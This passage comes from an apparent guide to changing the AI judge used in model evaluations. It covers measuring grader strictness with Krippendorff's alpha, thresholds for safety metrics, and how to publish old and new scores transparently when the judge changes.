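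The same model can be used to find out why two judges disagree. Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from the fitted model, remove each grader's overall strictness and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. In their example, alpha was below zero and rose substantially after the adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such differences, but not how large they are between real judges.

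Safety metrics need a tighter threshold than the widely used rule Dubois and colleagues mention, which treats a coefficient between −0.18 and 0.18 as negligible. With the coding above, a β₁ of 0.18 means a difference of 0.36 between the judges, enough to turn a rate of 4.0% into 5.6%. The framework also can't show which judge is right unless the graders include humans.

### Publishing the break

The old judge's figures should stay in the record because other people have already cited them. The evaluator can chart the old and new results as two lines that overlap on the rescored releases, and mark the date of the change. A note beside the chart should give both configurations, the number of outputs both judges scored, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, the shift with its interval, and each judge's TPR and FPR.

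Some past releases can't be rescored because nobody kept the outputs. If the tested model is still available, the evaluator can run the old prompts again and score the new answers with the new judge. If it isn't, the evaluator should keep the old figures on a separate line and not adjust them to look comparable with the new ones.
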